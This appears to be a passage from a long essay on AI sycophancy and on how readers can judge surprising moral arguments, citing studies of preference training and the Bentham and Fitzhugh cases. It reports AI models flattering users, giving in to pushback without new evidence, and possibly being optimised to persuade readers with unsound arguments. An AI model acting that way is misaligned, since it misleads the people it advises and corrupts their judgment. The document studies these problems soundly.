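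Yang and colleagues tested whether models acquire sycophancy during preference training. They used three small model families whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training: text prediction, imitation of example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) and preference training. Two of the families had a further stage that rewarded answers a program can verify. The researchers measured sycophancy at each stage with three benchmarks. The table gives the average scores on parts of ELEPHANT, where a higher score means more sycophancy.

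| Model | Text prediction only | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase came before preference training. Across all three benchmarks, the models had reached at least 92% of their later score by the time preference training began. That training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

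The three benchmarks don't show one trait steadily growing. When a user disputed a correct factual answer, models that had only learned to predict text gave in most often, and they gave in less often after learning from examples. Some of the early rise on ELEPHANT may also just be a model learning to sound like a polite assistant, because the scores mostly reflect reassurance, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

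Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly different training examples activated it. On average, the example answers activated it about as strongly as the preference data did, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers.

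This is decent evidence against blaming preference training alone, but it doesn't refute Sharma and colleagues. In all three families, the answers raters chose activated the sycophancy direction more strongly than the ones they rejected, which fits the claim that people reward flattery. Training on these preferences seems to have increased sycophancy only a little, perhaps because the models were already so sycophantic.

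Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier and indirectly, because many of the example answers came from larger models that developers had already trained on preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, and that results from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters may not hold for larger ones. The ELEPHANT averages leave out the paired test, so they don't show at which stage models learn to tell both sides that they are right.

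If models can learn flattery from other models' answers, a developer who stopped using ratings but trained on such answers could still produce a model that flatters users. Rewarding only verifiable answers might not help either. OLMo's final stage of training did this, and the model's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during that stage, for reasons nobody has explained.

### When a system should change its answer

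A system that never changed its answer in response to what a user said would be a poor adviser. The committee member may know something the system doesn't, such as that the hospital has already reserved places for the pigs at a sanctuary. When she asks what her values imply, what she says about them is also evidence. If she says that keeping commitments matters more to her than producing the best outcome, the system should make a different prediction for her than for a colleague with other priorities.

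Simply telling the system that it is wrong gives it much less information. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to 13 models, asked whether the behavior in them was morally wrong, and then disputed the answer without giving new evidence. On one set of real-world pictures, GPT-4o reversed its verdict in 2.5% of cases and InternVL3.5-38B in 65.6%. Not all reversals were deference, since one small model called practically every picture morally wrong after the objection.

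The models that were better at correcting their mistakes under pressure also tended to abandon more of their correct answers. Training a model to keep its answers under pressure could therefore make it worse at correcting its mistakes.

A change of view is legitimate if the user's contribution bears on the question and would have moved the system equally far coming from someone who hoped for the opposite answer. The sanctuary places should count the same whether the user or her colleague mentions them. Her disagreement alone might deserve some weight if she were a vet and the question were how much pain the operation causes, and it would deserve the same weight if her view made the study harder to approve.

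A user's feelings are the difficult case. If a user is distressed, the system can reasonably change its tone or save some of its criticism for later, but the distress doesn't make the juror's silence any more acceptable. Feelings are still part of the evidence about what someone would value on reflection. The committee member wanted to approve the study, but she also hated the thought of the killing. A sycophantic system would assume that her wish to approve it reflected her real values and try to soothe her discomfort. An honest system would have to consider that the discomfort might be the better guide to her values, and might have to tell her that it doesn't know which of the two she would still feel after a year of thought.

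## Why judging a moral argument may be as hard as producing one

A system that tells people what they want to hear would do less harm if they could recognize a bad moral argument. It is reasonable to hope they can, because people are often good judges of work they could not have done themselves. Few filmgoers could write a screenplay, but most notice when a plot makes no sense. The *generation-evaluation gap* is the difference in difficulty between producing good work and recognizing it. If this gap is wide in ethics, people could supervise a system that reasons about ethics better than they do.

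In *Can AI do philosophy?*, written as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, Matthew Adelstein (pen name Bentham's Bulldog) argues that people can generally recognize better philosophy than they can write. For example, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to match it. Adelstein therefore proposes that philosophers grade AI systems as the first step in a chain of successive AI judges. Carlsmith also wants developers to use this gap between recognizing and producing good philosophy, by having the best human evaluators assess philosophical reasoning that no human could have produced.

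Neither of them tests whether the gap exists in ethics, and the Parfit example supports less than it seems to, because recognizing skill is different from recognizing soundness. Many philosophers who admire Parfit reject his conclusions. For example, he argued that personal identity is not what matters in survival, and a reader can find that argument brilliant and still think it wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog wants the graders to score skill rather than conclusions, so that they don't just reward systems for agreeing with them, but also concedes that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. If the two argued equally well for contradictory verdicts, graders who scored only skill would pass both arguments. Unless what is right differs from person to person, at least one would be unsound.

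The essay answers that philosophers know more than skill at formal reasoning can explain. One of its examples is the knowledge that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, is false. In a world where everyone is in agony, the theory implies that adding a million people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement, because it would raise the average. Somebody had to think of this kind of case, but a reader can see within a minute why it counts against the theory.

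In ethics, therefore, judging an argument is easier than producing one, at least when the argument is a refutation. An argument for a new moral claim, such as the one about the hospital's pigs, is harder to judge because no single case can establish the claim.

### Readers who rejected their own arguments

According to the argumentative theory of reasoning, people reason mainly to convince others and to decide whether to accept others' arguments. This would explain why they are careless with their own arguments and demanding with other people's. Mercier and Sperber (2019), who developed the theory, predict that a speaker's reputation affects how hard listeners try to understand the speaker's reasons, but not how they judge those reasons at a given level of effort. A dishonest person's mathematical proof should convince a competent audience just as well as an honest person's. They cite an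 experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments similarly whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked 237 people in the United States to solve five logic puzzles by choosing one of five answers and explaining the choice. The participants then saw each puzzle again, with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their own answer. For one puzzle, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and explanation as another person's, and told the participant that she had originally chosen a different answer.

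When the researchers later described the trick, 47% of participants said they hadn't noticed it. These participants rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so they weren't just dismissing whatever a stranger wrote. In a second experiment with 174 people, those who missed the trick rejected their own argument 58% of the time.

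This is good evidence that people can judge an argument better than they could when they wrote it. However, the puzzles had right answers that followed from the text, which moral questions usually lack. The participants also believed they had given a different answer, so they thought the argument opposed their own view. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who agree with a conclusion check the argument for it less carefully and are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

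A sycophantic argument would tend to get this less careful reading. The committee member, who already wanted to approve the pig study, was in much the same position as a participant reviewing her own explanation.

### Four tasks for the reader of one argument

Even a reader with no preference has to do several different things to evaluate an argument. The system's case for retiring the pigs can be written out in five steps:

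1. Anyone who puts a creature at serious risk for the benefit of others owes that creature something.
2. The study puts the pigs at serious risk for the benefit of patients.
3. So the hospital owes the pigs something.
4. Once the hospital has killed a pig, it can no longer pay what it owes that pig.
5. So the hospital must keep the surviving pigs in comfort until they die of old age.

Having the text helps most with checking that the steps follow. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 5 doesn't follow from steps 3 and 4, because the hospital might already have settled its debt, for instance by giving the pigs an unusually good life before the operation. A careful reader can spot this without training in ethics and without being able to invent the argument. The system could repair the argument by adding that only lifelong care can settle the debt, but the reader would then have to decide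 whether that is true.

**Judging the premises.** Step 2 is a factual claim that a vet could confirm. Step 1 is a general moral principle, which people usually test by looking for a counterexample. An ambulance driver who speeds through town puts pedestrians at risk for her patient's benefit, but hardly anyone thinks she owes something to each pedestrian she passes safely. The system could reply that the risk to each pedestrian isn't serious, and the reader would then need a better case. The reader can judge such cases quickly once she has them, but the text doesn't supply them. So part of testing a moral premise is producing new moral arguments, which the system may do better than she can.

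The missing agreement between armies and soldiers is only one of several omissions. The argument also leaves out that a pig with an artificial valve may need medication for years and might not be comfortable at all, and that the money for its care could help someone else. It doesn't address whether the hospital may put the pigs at risk in the first place, and being willing to make up for a harm doesn't always make it acceptable to cause it. To find these omissions, the reader has to make her own list of what matters, which is a large part of the work of writing a moral argument. A well-organized text may make this harder because its list already looks complete.

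Suppose she has found all the relevant considerations, and lifelong care for the pigs would cost as much as heart surgery for three patients. She still has to decide how much a debt to a pig counts against an operation for a person. The system can assert an answer, but she can evaluate it only by weighing the same things herself. Judging this part of the argument is therefore no easier than producing it, and two readers who agree about everything else may still disagree about the weights.

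In this example, checking is much easier than producing when it comes to the logic, and to a counterexample that someone has already found to a premise. For the rest of the argument, the difference is much smaller or absent. A reader who checks only the logic may feel that she has examined the whole argument, because the logic is the part she can finish checking.

### Why a proof or a program is different

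Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A mathematical proof written in full formal detail can also be easy to check, because a simple program can check each step separately, and the proof is valid if every step is.

A valid proof also remains valid whatever else the reader learns, but most moral arguments are *defeasible*, meaning that new information can undermine them without showing that anything in them was false. For example, the soldiers' agreement weakens the comparison with pigs without making any sentence in it false. Checking each part of such an argument is therefore not enough to judge it.

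This may also limit how far the point about the scoundrel's proof applies to ethics, because the source of an argument is part of the evidence for readers who can't fully check it.

Programs are harder to check than formal proofs, since a faulty program may pass every test someone thinks of. But people can run the program, and if it miscalculates their taxes, they have a good chance of finding out.

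Carlsmith notes that people can find partial substitutes for such feedback even in fields where it comes late. Nobody can grade a forecast for 2040 yet, but people can grade the same forecaster's shorter-range or older forecasts. Similarly, developers can't safely run an experiment to test an argument that a very powerful AI system is harmless, but they can examine how well similar arguments held up for systems that could do less damage. In both cases, people can test a method on questions with known answers before relying on it elsewhere.

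Ethics has no such substitute, as Carlsmith points out, and this affects the judges as well as the systems they judge. A forecaster can learn from her record that confident economists impressed her too easily, and correct for it. Someone who has evaluated moral arguments for thirty years has no comparable record of how often she was fooled.

Carlsmith thinks the tools for eliciting other kinds of research that are hard to test will mostly carry over to this problem, and that training systems in related skills, such as logic, legal analysis and well-calibrated forecasting, would plausibly help. Those skills would help a judge check an argument's steps and facts, but it is less clear that they would help anyone decide how much a debt to a pig should count.

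### Professional philosophers and the order of the cases

Moral philosophers are the obvious people to ask for better moral judgments. Experiments showed that irrelevant factors affect lay people's intuitions about moral cases, but nearly all the early experiments left out philosophers. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes the resulting *expertise defense*, which holds that findings about lay people can't simply be extended to trained philosophers.

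In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected all three groups about equally. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In a larger 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The main cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

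Each participant saw Switch and one of the other two cases, and rated both from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The table shows how many gave both cases the same rating.

| Group and cases | Same rating when Switch came first | Same rating when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
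| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Whether it is worse to push a man than to divert a boxcar presumably doesn't depend on which case someone reads first. The order seems to have affected ethics specialists more than other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Philosophers who said they had expertise on these specific problems, or had held a stable opinion before the study, were no less affected.

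The researchers also told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49 for the others, but the order effects were no smaller.

Wording had an even larger effect. In a second set of problems, participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky response when the results were given as deaths, and 32% did when the same results were given as lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

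The later study did not replicate one 2012 result. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. With one order 62% endorsed it, and with the other 46% did. In the later study, the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no real difference. So order may affect judgments about cases much more reliably than it affects endorsement of principles.

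Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their main result. They are still inclined to think that the very best experts wouldn't be so easily swayed, and they allow that some of the shifts may have a rational explanation. The participants reflected for only a minute or two, much less time than a philosopher would spend on a paper. They also judged cases rather than arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence.

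These findings are compatible because philosophical training may improve people's ability to check reasoning without making their verdicts on cases more stable. But readers use such verdicts to test premises and weigh considerations, so unstable verdicts would affect both tasks, and having the argument written out doesn't make either one easier. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias more effectively than reflection does, but ethics doesn't provide such feedback.

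Using a language model as the judge instead of philosophers doesn't obviously solve this problem. The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment mostly agreed with human raters, but that doesn't show that they preferred sounder arguments.

### When the author is trying to fool the judge

The philosophers were reacting to orders that the researchers had chosen at random, but an AI system could learn which order, wording or analogy most persuades its readers. Dai (2019), a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future probably requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions. Dai expects that AI systems will be optimized for persuasion and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments designed to manipulate them.

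Readers' lack of feedback makes this worse. A developer can measure within a day whether an argument changed readers' minds and train the system on the result, but the readers may never find out whether they were right to change their minds. Over time, the system gets better at persuading readers, who get little practice at resisting it.

Dai wants AI systems to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. He suggests that one way to do this is to solve *metaphilosophy*, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. A developer could then check a moral argument against an explicit standard instead of asking whether readers liked it.

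The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was more optimistic in the comments on the post. He suggested that careful overseers could use an AI system to study how arguments corrupt people's values, and have it hold back potentially corrupting questions until the overseers understand the problem. He also guessed that AI might speed up philosophy more than technology, because people are barely capable of philosophy and so have more room to improve. He called the intuitions behind this guess fragile and probably wrong.

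Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so a system that is bad at philosophy won't be much help with it. This doesn't rule out help from a system that is better than people at philosophy, but the overseers would still have to decide whether its theory of good arguments was right, and they might have only their existing, fallible judgment to rely on.

An AI system could also propose an economic policy that looks good and is bad, but Dai says people can probably recover from that. Recovering from a bad moral argument may be harder, because it can change the standards people would use to notice the mistake. If the system convinced the committee that animal suffering doesn't matter, its members would no longer see later reports of suffering pigs as evidence of a mistake.

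### How much a judge's acceptance is worth

The value of a judge's acceptance also depends on what share of the arguments are sound. Earlier examples assumed half, which is probably too high for novel moral arguments, because new moral principles are easy to propose but few survive scrutiny.

Suppose instead that 10% of novel moral arguments are sound and that a judge accepts 80% of the sound ones. If *f* is the false acceptance rate, then

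chance that an accepted argument is sound = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × *f*)

Out of 1,000 arguments, 100 are sound, and the judge accepts 80 of them. The judge also accepts 41% of the 900 unsound arguments, or 369, so only 80 of the 449 accepted arguments are sound.

| False acceptance rate | Unsound arguments accepted, out of 900 | Chance that an accepted argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
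| 65% | 585 | 12% |
| 41% | 369 | 18% |
| About 9% | 80 | 50% |
| About 1% | 9 | 90% |

The first two rates come from Wen and colleagues' reading task, the first after training on approval and the second before it. The setup of that training is disputed. These rates only illustrate the arithmetic, and the true rate for moral arguments could be higher or lower. The 10% and 80% are invented. But if only around 10% of novel arguments are sound, a judge has to be very hard to fool before her acceptance makes an argument more likely sound than not.

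The results of Trouche and colleagues make such a low rate seem unlikely for ordinary readers. Participants who didn't notice that they were judging their own arguments accepted 59% of those for right answers and 34% of those for wrong ones. At those rates, if 10% of arguments were sound, an accepted argument would have a 16% chance of being sound. The arguments were about logic puzzles, and the participants believed that someone else had written them to dispute their answers, which should have made them unusually critical. But they were also prone to the mistakes they were judging, having made them a few minutes earlier.

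Using several judges would help if they made their mistakes independently. With a false acceptance rate of 41%, an argument that four independent judges all accepted would have a 62% chance of being sound. With a rate of 65%, the chance would be 20%. But human judges are not independent. In the trolley experiments, the order of the cases shifted the judgments of philosophers and other academics in the same direction. An argument that exploits a weakness all four judges share could be accepted by all of them almost as easily as by one.

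Being stricter doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a judge becomes suspicious of anything strange and accepts only 5% of unsound arguments, but also just 10% of sound ones. An accepted argument would still have only an 18% chance of being sound, about the same as with the lenient judge who accepts 41% of unsound arguments, and the strict judge would have rejected 90 of the 100 sound arguments instead of 20. In an interview published by Forethought, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discuss a related danger: selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird could lock in something mediocre. A hospital that adopted this policy would accept much less sophistry, but it would also miss most of the new moral insights that a better reasoner could offer.

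## Testing a surprising moral argument on its merits

People who judge a moral argument only by whether it convinces them are easy to fool. More specific questions may help. The committee member can ask seven such questions about the system's case for retiring the pigs without knowing how the system works, although none is reliable on its own.

### Taking the argument apart

She can start by restating the argument in plain words, without the analogies and the confident tone. If it convinced her because of how it sounded, the plain version should convince her less. Restating also exposes words that change meaning. The system says a hospital that puts pigs at risk "owes" them something. If she replaces "owes them something" with "has some reason to treat them well", the argument no longer requires lifelong care, because a comfortable month and a painless death might also count as good treatment.

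She should do the rewriting herself, since the system could write a plain version that is just as slanted. She also has to be careful about what she removes, because the wounded soldiers are a rhetorical flourish but also the only support the system gave for its first premise.

Next, she can look for the premise that makes the conclusion surprising. If people already accepted every premise and the conclusion followed easily, someone would probably have drawn it long ago. Here the new premise is that imposing a serious risk for the benefit of others creates a debt, so she should spend most of her time on it. This method works badly when an author spreads the novelty over many small steps. A reader who examines ten independent premises one by one may find nothing to object to, but if each is 95% likely to be true, there is only a 60% chance that all of them are.

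A third question is whether the same reasoning would support something abhorrent. Suppose the hospital tested the valve on orphans too young to consent and then cared for the survivors for life. That would meet the system's condition, but nobody should approve the study. The system had claimed only that lifelong care was necessary, while the committee member voted as if it were enough. To justify her vote, she needs a further premise about why the hospital may put pigs at risk at all. This test is limited because it relies on her existing sense of what is abhorrent, which a real moral insight might correct.

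She can also ask whose interests or self-image the argument serves. This one serves hers, because it lets her approve the study without thinking about the killing. People check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion, and even an inconvenient conclusion can flatter a reader who likes to think she is braver than her neighbors. She should look harder for a flaw when an argument serves her, but she shouldn't assume there is one, because a convenient conclusion can be true.

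### When the conclusion still seems wrong

A reader may find no flaw in a moral argument and still be sure that its conclusion is false. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered skeptics about the external world by saying that he was more certain he had hands than he was of their premises. A reader can give a similar *Moorean reply* to a moral argument. If they are surer that the conclusion is false than that all the premises are true, they should infer that a premise is false, even if they can't say which one.

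The laws of probability limit how far confidence in the premises and doubt about the conclusion can go together. When a conclusion follows from its premises,

chance that the conclusion is false ≤ sum of the chances that each premise is false

Suppose an argument has four premises and a reader is 90% sure of each. Her doubts add up to 40%, so she should consider the conclusion at least 60% likely. If she considers it only 10% likely, she has to trust either the premises less or the conclusion more, but this calculation doesn't determine which.

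The Moorean reply is sensible when the intuition is very secure. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) is willing to give up many common moral beliefs, but he finds it implausible that skeptical arguments show that no one knows whether Ted Bundy's murders were wrong. However, people can feel just as certain about a prejudice, so it matters where the certainty comes from.

### Explaining the intuition away

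In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argues that philosophers should stop rejecting moral theories just because they clash with common intuitions. He writes that if those intuitions are left over from our evolutionary history, it isn't clear why they should have any normative force.

Singer's main example is the difference between pushing a man in front of a trolley and diverting the trolley with a switch. Using brain scans, Joshua Greene and colleagues linked cases like pushing to stronger emotional responses. Singer argues that we evolved a strong reaction to pushing and none to switches because, for most of human evolution, people could kill each other only at close range. He doubts that this difference in method matters morally.

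An argument of this kind is a *debunking argument*, meant to show that a belief comes from a process that doesn't track the truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that he was given a pill designed to make him believe it. He has lost his justification for the belief, but it could still be true.

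Huemer therefore distinguishes undercutting an intuition from rebutting it. Evidence that evolution or culture programmed us to condemn incest would undercut the intuition that incest is wrong, but showing that incest is permissible would take a separate moral argument. Likewise, a reader who explains away her discomfort about killing the pigs has not shown that the hospital may kill them.

Huemer gives four rules for deciding which intuitions to trust:

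- Rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together rather than on any single one.
- Avoid intuitions that few people share, that are specific to one's own culture, or that praise its practices over those of others.
- Distrust intuitions that favor behavior likely to promote reproduction, particularly if they don't fit with other intuitions.
- Distrust intuitions that favor oneself.

He explains the first rule with the example of six witnesses to a robbery, who are questioned separately about the license plate of the getaway car. Two give the same number and the other four give four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the number that two of them agree on is very probably right, because two witnesses guessing at random would have only about a one in 145 million chance of agreeing on the same wrong number. People in one culture learn many of their moral intuitions from the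 same sources, so these intuitions are less independent than the witnesses' reports, and agreement among them is weaker evidence.

Emotion and culture influence abstract principles less than they influence intuitions about particular cases, but Huemer warns that people tend to accept a general claim after thinking only of typical examples. The system's first premise sounds right when one thinks of soldiers, but much less so when one thinks of pedestrians and a speeding ambulance. A reader who is suspicious of her intuition about the conclusion should be just as suspicious of the premises.

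### The worry that debunking proves too much

Natural selection presumably influenced most of what people value. If that were enough to discredit an intuition, we would have to give up our concern for our children along with our reaction to pushing strangers. Dale and Saad similarly suggest that an AI system that learned to accept a debunking argument against favoring one's own species might go on to discard justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

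A debunking argument that discredited all moral intuitions would also discredit the premises of the surprising argument it was meant to support. Singer's work, for example, relies on intuitions. Harman (2015) points out in *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* that Singer's famous argument for giving to famine relief starts from the claim that a man walking past a drowning child ought to save the child even if his suit gets muddy.

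A debunking argument is useful only if it weakens the rejected intuition more than it weakens the premises. Showing that the intuition is emotional isn't enough. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites an alternative view on which emotional reactions are harmless shortcuts, and a shortcut can be reliable. Huemer's rules are meant to identify a difference in reliability, but they leave a lot of room for choice.

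Hauskeller (2015), in *Peter Singer on Ethics and Intuitions*, complains that ethicists, especially broadly utilitarian ones, increasingly use scientific findings to declare common moral convictions unfounded. Dale and Saad note that sophisticated agents can generate evolutionary debunking arguments easily and flexibly. That flexibility is a problem when the author wants to win the argument. A persuasive AI system could presumably produce a plausible evolutionary story about any intuition that made its reader hesitate. The reader should ask whether an equally good story would discredit the opposite intuition. For example, evolution might explain both why people feel protective toward helpless animals and why they are comfortable using animals for their own benefit.

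### Waiting for the critics

The last test is to wait, read the best critics and see whether the argument is still convincing. People get used to a clever analogy, and a critic may notice what the author left out. Time alone also weakens persuasion. In the 2026 experiments that compared AI systems with champion debaters, most of the AI systems' effect on opinions had faded when participants answered again five to ten months later.

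A reader can lose a conviction because she forgot a good argument, or keep it because she has defended it in public and would be embarrassed to back down. The test also depends on who the critics are. Those best placed to object may be dead, unable to publish, or animals such as pigs, which can't argue.

### Bentham in 1785 and Fitzhugh in 1857

We can try these tests on two historical arguments that most readers today would judge very differently. Both opposed views that were widespread at the time, and both authors claimed to follow reason where others followed habit. For a fair trial, we have to use only what a reader could have known then.

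The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote *Offences Against One's Self* in about 1785, when English law punished sodomy with hanging. The essay was not published until 1978. In it, he argues that consensual sex between men causes neither of them pain and gives nobody else anything to fear. He treats sex with an unwilling partner as a different offense, akin to rape.

Bentham then examines the usual reasons for punishing sex between men. Montesquieu claimed that it weakens men, but Bentham answers that the ancient Greeks and Romans practiced it widely and were reputed to be stronger and braver than any modern people. Voltaire worried about its effect on population. Bentham replies that the food supply limits population, and that if concern for population justified burning such men alive, monks ought to be roasted over a slow fire. He suspects that the real motive is disgust, which people too easily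 turn into a wish to punish.

George Fitzhugh's *Cannibals all! or, Slaves without masters* (Richmond, Virginia, 1857) defends slavery by attacking wage labor. Fitzhugh argues that the owner of capital lives on other people's work just as a slaveholder does, but that a slaveholder must feed his slaves when they are old or sick, while an employer can leave his workers to starve. He concludes that free workers are slaves without masters, and worse off than real slaves. He calls the enslaved people of the South "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world".

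The table gives my reading of how each argument would have done at the time.

| Test | Bentham | Fitzhugh | Favors Bentham? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate it plainly | Mostly survives | Relies on two meanings of "slave" | Yes |
| Check the new premise | Supported by a comparison with heresy | Contradicted by available testimony | Yes |
| Look for abhorrent parallels | Would end punishment for bestiality | Would allow the enslavement of white workers | No |
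| Ask whom it serves | No obvious gain for the author | Slaveholders, including his intended readers | Yes |
| Weigh it against intuition | Most readers would reject it | Many Southern readers would accept it | No |
| Explain the intuition away | Good explanation available | Poor explanation available | Partly |
| Wait for critics | No public criticism | Author debated opponents and kept his view | No |

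### Tests that separate them

Bentham's argument still holds in plain words: the law should punish only to prevent harm, these acts harm nobody, so the law shouldn't punish them. Fitzhugh's argument fails because it depends on calling both wage workers and enslaved people slaves. In plain words, a wage worker must work for someone or go hungry, while an enslaved person must work for one particular owner, who can sell him away from his family. That comparison doesn't show that the enslaved person is better off.

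Part of Fitzhugh's argument is sound. He describes Irish tenants who paid so much rent that they starved, and it was reasonable to be angry about that. But this is a reason to treat free workers better, and it doesn't justify owning people.

Bentham's new premise is that disgust at what two willing people do in private doesn't justify punishing them. He supports it by asking how a Protestant who burned men for sodomy on the ground of disgust could object when the Spanish burned Moors or the Portuguese burned Jews on the same ground. An English reader in 1785 could have checked this against beliefs he already held.

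Fitzhugh's argument depends on the claim that enslaved people were content. He simply asserts this in the opening chapter, claiming that they worked short hours and slept soundly. A reader in 1857 had good reasons to doubt him. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote in his 1845 autobiography that enslaved people told strangers they were content because they might be sold for complaining. Congress had also passed a law in 1850 to force the return of people who escaped, which it would have had little reason to do if enslaved people were content.

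The argument also clearly served Fitzhugh himself, who had obtained a small plantation through marriage, according to Documenting the American South's summary of *Cannibals All!*. In the book's introduction, he writes that he had spent years "gradually and cautiously testing public opinion at the South", and had found it ready for a bolder defense of slavery. He was confident that he was addressing "a public predisposed to approve", which makes his method uncomfortably close to training on approval.

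Bentham had no such audience, and his notes show that he was anxious about expressing his views. He writes that he tormented himself for years to find a sufficient reason for the law's severity. He also rejects a popular argument for his own side, that punishing the practice advertises it, because he thinks the facts contradict this argument. And he grants that harm to women would be a good reason to want to restrain the practice, though not necessarily by punishment. He seems like someone who would have reached another conclusion if the considerations had been different.

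Still, a hostile reader in 1785 might have assumed that anyone who wrote such a defense had a personal interest in it. The test has the same problem with Douglass, who had an obvious interest in abolishing slavery and was right about it.

### Tests that fail to separate them

Looking for abhorrent parallels would have counted heavily against Bentham's argument. He admits that his reasoning also applies to bestiality, and says there is no use in punishing that either. Most of his contemporaries would have taken this as proof that he had gone wrong. Fitzhugh's reasoning applies to white workers as well as Black ones, and he seems willing to accept this. He predicts that the world will fall back on slavery when every other social system has failed. Both men accept a conclusion that many of their readers would find outrageous, so readers can't use the test to distinguish the two arguments unless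 they already know which conclusion deserves the outrage.

The Moorean reply does worse, because in these cases it mostly confirmed the moral views each reader already held. An ordinary English reader in 1785 was probably much surer that sodomy was an abomination than that the law should punish only harm, so he would have rejected Bentham's argument and felt entirely reasonable. An abolitionist had a strong intuition against Fitzhugh's conclusion and correctly used it to reject the argument, but a Southern slaveholder had no such intuition to weigh against the premises.

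Explaining the intuition away helps more, but only if the reader applies all of Huemer's rules. Disgust at sex between men was a strong emotion, and Bentham's ancient examples showed that it was specific to certain cultures. Once Bentham had answered the claims about harm, little else supported the intuition. Huemer considers sexual morality the clearest area for revising common moral beliefs, but that was much easier to think in 2008, when he was writing, than in Bentham's time.

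On its own, the rule about culture would also have helped Fitzhugh, who could have dismissed the intuition that slavery is wrong as a recent local fashion. Huemer lists slavery among the practices that many societies have accepted, and Fitzhugh appeals to two thousand years of approval for Aristotle's views. But the other rules count against him. The intuition that slavery is wrong fits with much else that people believed, such as that it is wrong to kidnap someone or sell a child away from its mother. Unlike slaveholders who found slavery natural, free Northerners who condemned it were also not favoring themselves.

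Judging Fitzhugh and Bentham by their exposure to critics would have favored Fitzhugh. He debated abolitionists during a visit to Boston and New Haven in 1855 and came home as convinced as before. He took the North's failure to answer his charges as an admission that they were true. The abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator* gave his *Cannibals All!* more attention than any other book in the paper's history, according to the description of a modern edition. Bentham could only imagine his critics, because publishing was too risky. When a society punishes one side for speaking, surviving public debate is poor evidence that an argument is sound.

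### Allowing for hindsight

We could easily apply the tests more generously to Bentham because we like his conclusion, but his essay contains serious mistakes. He says that masturbation ruins people's health, citing agreement among all physicians. His evidence about famous Greek and Roman soldiers is weak, because a few brave men can't show that a practice has no effect on health. Much of that evidence concerns men's relations with boys, as he notes, so it is a poor guide to relations between adults. A reader today would also want to know how a boy could count as a willing partner.

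His central argument doesn't depend on this evidence, since it was up to those who wanted to hang men for the practice to show that it did harm. But a careful reader in 1785 could have found several false or doubtful claims and stopped reading. Fitzhugh was right that many free workers lived in misery. A reader who counted each author's true statements might not have seen much difference between them.

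Two arguments can't show how often the tests work, particularly when we chose them because we think we know whether they are sound. At most, they suggest that restating an argument, checking its new premise and asking who benefits from it is more useful than comparing its conclusion with what already seems obvious.

### The price of being hard to convince

A reader who accepts a surprising moral argument only if it passes all seven tests would rightly reject Fitzhugh's argument. But in 1785 she would also have rejected Bentham's, because his conclusion would have struck her as abhorrent and no critic had yet had a chance to answer it. If she drops the tests that Bentham's argument fails, she can accept it, but she is also more easily misled by a more skillful writer than Fitzhugh, who avoids the double meaning of "slave" and hides who benefits from the argument.

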